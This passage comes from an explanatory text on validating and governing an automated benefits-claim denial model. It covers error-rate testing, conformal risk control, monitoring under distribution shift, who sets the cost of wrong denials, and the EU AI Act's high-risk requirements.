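The next step is to test the threshold on claims that were not used to choose it. Suppose the office checks 300 decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To say the same of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 decisions without an error. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the rate. One error raises the number needed for 1% from about 300 to 473, and two errors raise it to 628.

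The office has to check the kind of decision its promise describes. It needs 300 valid claims to limit the share of valid claims it denies, but 300 denials to limit the share of denials that are wrong. Collecting those denials would take six weeks if it denied 200 claims a month. In the example, 2% of denials are wrong, so the office can't honestly promise 1%. If it checked 200 denials and found four mistakes, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 4.5% were wrong.

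Repeated testing makes a passing result weaker evidence. If a vendor tries 20 models that each have a true error rate of 1%, using a fresh sample of 300 cases for each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make no errors. The office should therefore fix the model, the threshold and the pass mark before it looks at the test cases.

A test on old files also can't show how staff and claimants will behave once the system is running. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes requiring stronger evidence as the stakes rise. For welfare eligibility, it would require a limited field trial with monitoring and a stopping rule, followed by certification and continuing review. The office could begin by running the model silently alongside its existing procedure, so that nobody loses money because of an untested score.

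### Conformal risk control

The office may also want to cap an error rate directly, for example by denying no more than 1% of valid claims. "Conformal Risk Control" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected error rate within such a limit.

1. It collects 999 claims that investigators have found to be valid and that the model didn't learn from.
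2. It starts with a threshold so high that the system would deny none of them, then lowers it step by step and counts the denials.
3. At each step it adds one to the count, as if the next claim were certain to be an error, and divides by 1,000.
4. It keeps the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 1%, which means that the system would deny at most nine of the 999.

With *n* valid claims, *k* denials among them and a limit of α, the condition is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α. If the next valid claim comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The system denies it only if its score is among the ten highest, which has a 1% chance.

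The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it ignores the cost ratio. A model that scored claims at random would satisfy the cap while denying 1% of honest claimants for no reason. The office should therefore calculate both thresholds and use the higher one. In the example, a threshold of 0.944 denies only 4 of 8,740 valid claims, so the cap makes no difference.

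The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 999 claims the office might have drawn. For the set it did draw, there is about a 46% chance that the real rate is above 1%, and a 7% chance that it is above 1.5%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a similar figure of 48% for 500 cases and a limit of 10%. An office that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can allow only four denials among the 999 instead of nine. That stricter limit is valid only if the office sets the threshold once. The paper provides a larger safety margin that remains valid however often the office adds cases and recalculates.

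The original method requires an error measure that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The share of valid claims denied meets this condition, but the share of denials that are wrong doesn't. If 5 of 100 denials are wrong and a higher threshold removes 50 of the correct ones, the share of wrong denials doubles to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to measures that can rise, including the error rate among the cases a system decides for itself. The extended guarantee allows the error to exceed the limit by some amount, which is larger if adding or removing one calibration case can move the threshold a long way.

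An overall limit can also hide a failure on the cases that matter most. An office with a 13% limit on wrong decisions could approve every claim, since only 12.6% are invalid. Singh and colleagues tested a related method on 15 datasets in which one class was rare. They found that it could meet its overall target while covering less than 1% of the rare cases, and that setting a separate limit for each class fixed this. The same problem arises with groups of people, as the face searches showed. A 1% error limit across all valid claims permits a 20% error rate in a group that makes up 5% of them.

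### When the claims change

All these guarantees assume that future claims resemble the ones the office used for calibration. *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (Sharma, Saini and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for a related method that forecasts the capacity of satellite internet links. The method was supposed to overestimate capacity no more than 35% of the time. When the researchers split the data at random into calibration and test sets, it met the limit on all three datasets. When they calibrated on earlier data and tested on later data, as an operator would have to, it met the limit on only one. The office should likewise test on its most recent months rather than on a random sample from several years.

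Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, ran a harsher test by moving models to a different hospital. The study trained five models to detect kidney disease in patients from an Indian hospital and used a conformal method to give each patient a set of possible diagnoses, which was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. It did so for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients, depending on the model, but for only 21% to 25% of patients in Boston. Nothing in the models' excellent results in India indicated that this would happen. The Boston sample had just 97 patients, far fewer of them were ill, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so most deployers should expect a smaller decline.

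Each of the benefits office's guarantees can fail for a different reason. Suppose a crackdown halves the odds that a claim is invalid, while valid and invalid claims look the same as before. A claim that the model scores at 0.95 then has about a 0.90 probability of being invalid, so it should go to a reviewer instead of being denied. The 1% cap still holds because it concerns only valid claims. It may fail if valid claims start to look different, for example because more honest claimants have irregular earnings from delivery work.

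*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows that when the mix of cases changes, the error rate can exceed its cap by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.03, the error rate under a 1% cap could reach 4%. Recalibrating on fresh cases with known answers restores the original guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a deployer can instead give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones, but it must know how the mix has changed.

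The office can monitor its denials to learn when to recalibrate. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that works like a series of bets. Suppose the office wants no more than 5% of its denials to be wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 2.9 for each checked denial that was wrong and by 0.9 for each that was right. At an error rate of 5%, these bets break even on average, so the stake is unlikely to grow large unless the real rate is higher. If the office raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. If the error rate rose to 15%, the alarm would typically come after about 50 checked denials.

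The method of Timans and colleagues needs the right answer after every decision, and a benefits office rarely gets it. Appeals reveal some wrong denials, but the people the office has wronged most may be the least able to appeal. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) partly addresses this problem by combining occasional known outcomes with a second model's predictions. In an experiment on forest data, this detected a breach much sooner than using the known outcomes alone. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which examines when to recalibrate or retrain a credit-risk model, leaves late and missing outcomes to future work. The safest course is for the office to find the right answers itself by reinvestigating, say, 50 randomly chosen denials every month, along with some approvals.

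### Who decides what the errors cost

The procedure so far takes the ratio of nine to one as given. An office that counted only its own losses would choose a very different ratio. If a wrong denial costs it half a unit in appeals and a wrong approval costs it 1, its threshold under Kaplan's rule is 0.5/1.5, or one-third. It would deny 200 valid claims a month instead of 20, and its accounts would improve. Unlike a judge deciding between two parties, a benefits office saves money whenever it denies a claim.

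Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, argue that organisations give too much weight to the cost of trusting a dishonest person and too little to the less visible cost of distrusting an honest one. They cite an automated welfare system in Indiana, built to cut spending, which removed thousands of people who were entitled to help and told them they had failed "to cooperate in establishing eligibility". Officials who expect widespread fraud may take many denials as proof that the system works, and so never look for mistakes.

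The office might try to avoid the problem by having data scientists estimate *p* and a minister or legislature set the costs, much as Tribe wanted rule-makers and not juries to weigh the harms. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar division since Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner observed that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, and can report probabilities for others to act on. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has already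 accepted that the probability is correct.

Heather Douglas developed the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Douglas showed that it also arises long before the final conclusion. In research on dioxin, for example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Anyone who classified a borderline slide risked overstating or understating the danger. The benefits office faces the same choice when it labels its training data. If it counts every claim with a missing signature as invalid, the model will learn to find disorganised people, and a carefully chosen threshold of 0.9 won't protect them. Dividing the work is still sensible because it stops data scientists from choosing the cost ratio by default, but whoever sets the costs should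 also approve the definition of an invalid claim.

The people affected should have a say in the cost ratio. The quickest way to consult them is to ask how many times as bad a wrong denial is as a wrong approval, but few people think in ratios, and the answers on cancer screening varied enormously. Choosing between results is easier. Starting from a threshold of 0.9, the office could ask whether people would accept 180 more wrong denials a month to stop 420 more wrong approvals. Anyone who refuses thinks a wrong denial is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrong approval. The office could then ask whether they would accept the last 16 wrong denials at the 0.9 threshold to prevent 184 wrong approvals. Anyone who agrees puts the ratio below 11.5.

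Such answers are only as reliable as people's knowledge of what a denial does. The office could follow claimants who won their appeals and record the debts, evictions and illnesses they had while waiting. These records would not show how much such harms should count against public money. To get an informed judgment on that, the office could ask a panel of claimants and taxpayers to hear the evidence and then choose between sets of results. A panel would cost more than a survey, but the office would need it only when it set or revised the ratio.

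Some disagreement about the ratio will remain, and the office can check whether it changes any decisions. If some panel members put the ratio at 5 and others at 20, the threshold for denial without review lies between 0.83 and 0.95. With perfect reviewers, it lies between 0.90 and 0.975. In both cases, the disagreement affects only the 200 claims at 0.92. Reviewing them is safer because it costs 0.1 units more per claim than denial if the ratio is 5, but saves 1.1 units if it is 20.

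Other people will refuse to name any ratio, because they think no amount of money justifies leaving an honest family without food. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, calls these protected values, which can't be traded off against other values. The office can respect them by limiting error rates instead of setting a cost ratio. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (Hjort, 1986), a monograph on software that read maps, includes a method for choosing which cases to leave in doubt so that every error rate stays below a set limit. The strictest limit would be to let no machine deny a claim. Kaivanto also argues that nobody can credibly identify the costs of error for a general-purpose AI model, because it has so many uses. The benefits office can identify its costs only because it began with a single action.

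### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, normally the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life and to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must also define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before it is used. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must state that level, and how it measured accuracy, in the instructions for use.

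Neither article gives a number or a cost ratio. Accuracy alone can be misleading. In the example without reviewers, a threshold of 0.5 produces correct decisions on 93.4% of claims and a threshold of 0.9 on 91.0%, but the 0.5 threshold causes more than twice as much harm. A provider that wants to test against a suitable threshold should therefore report wrong denials and wrong approvals separately, and say how it weighed them.

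If the office builds its own model, it is the provider and has these duties. If it buys one, the duties fall on a vendor who may not know how a denial affects the office's claimants. The office must then follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. As a public body, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. A vendor's stated accuracy applies only to the threshold the vendor tested, so an office that changes the threshold needs a new test.

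None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
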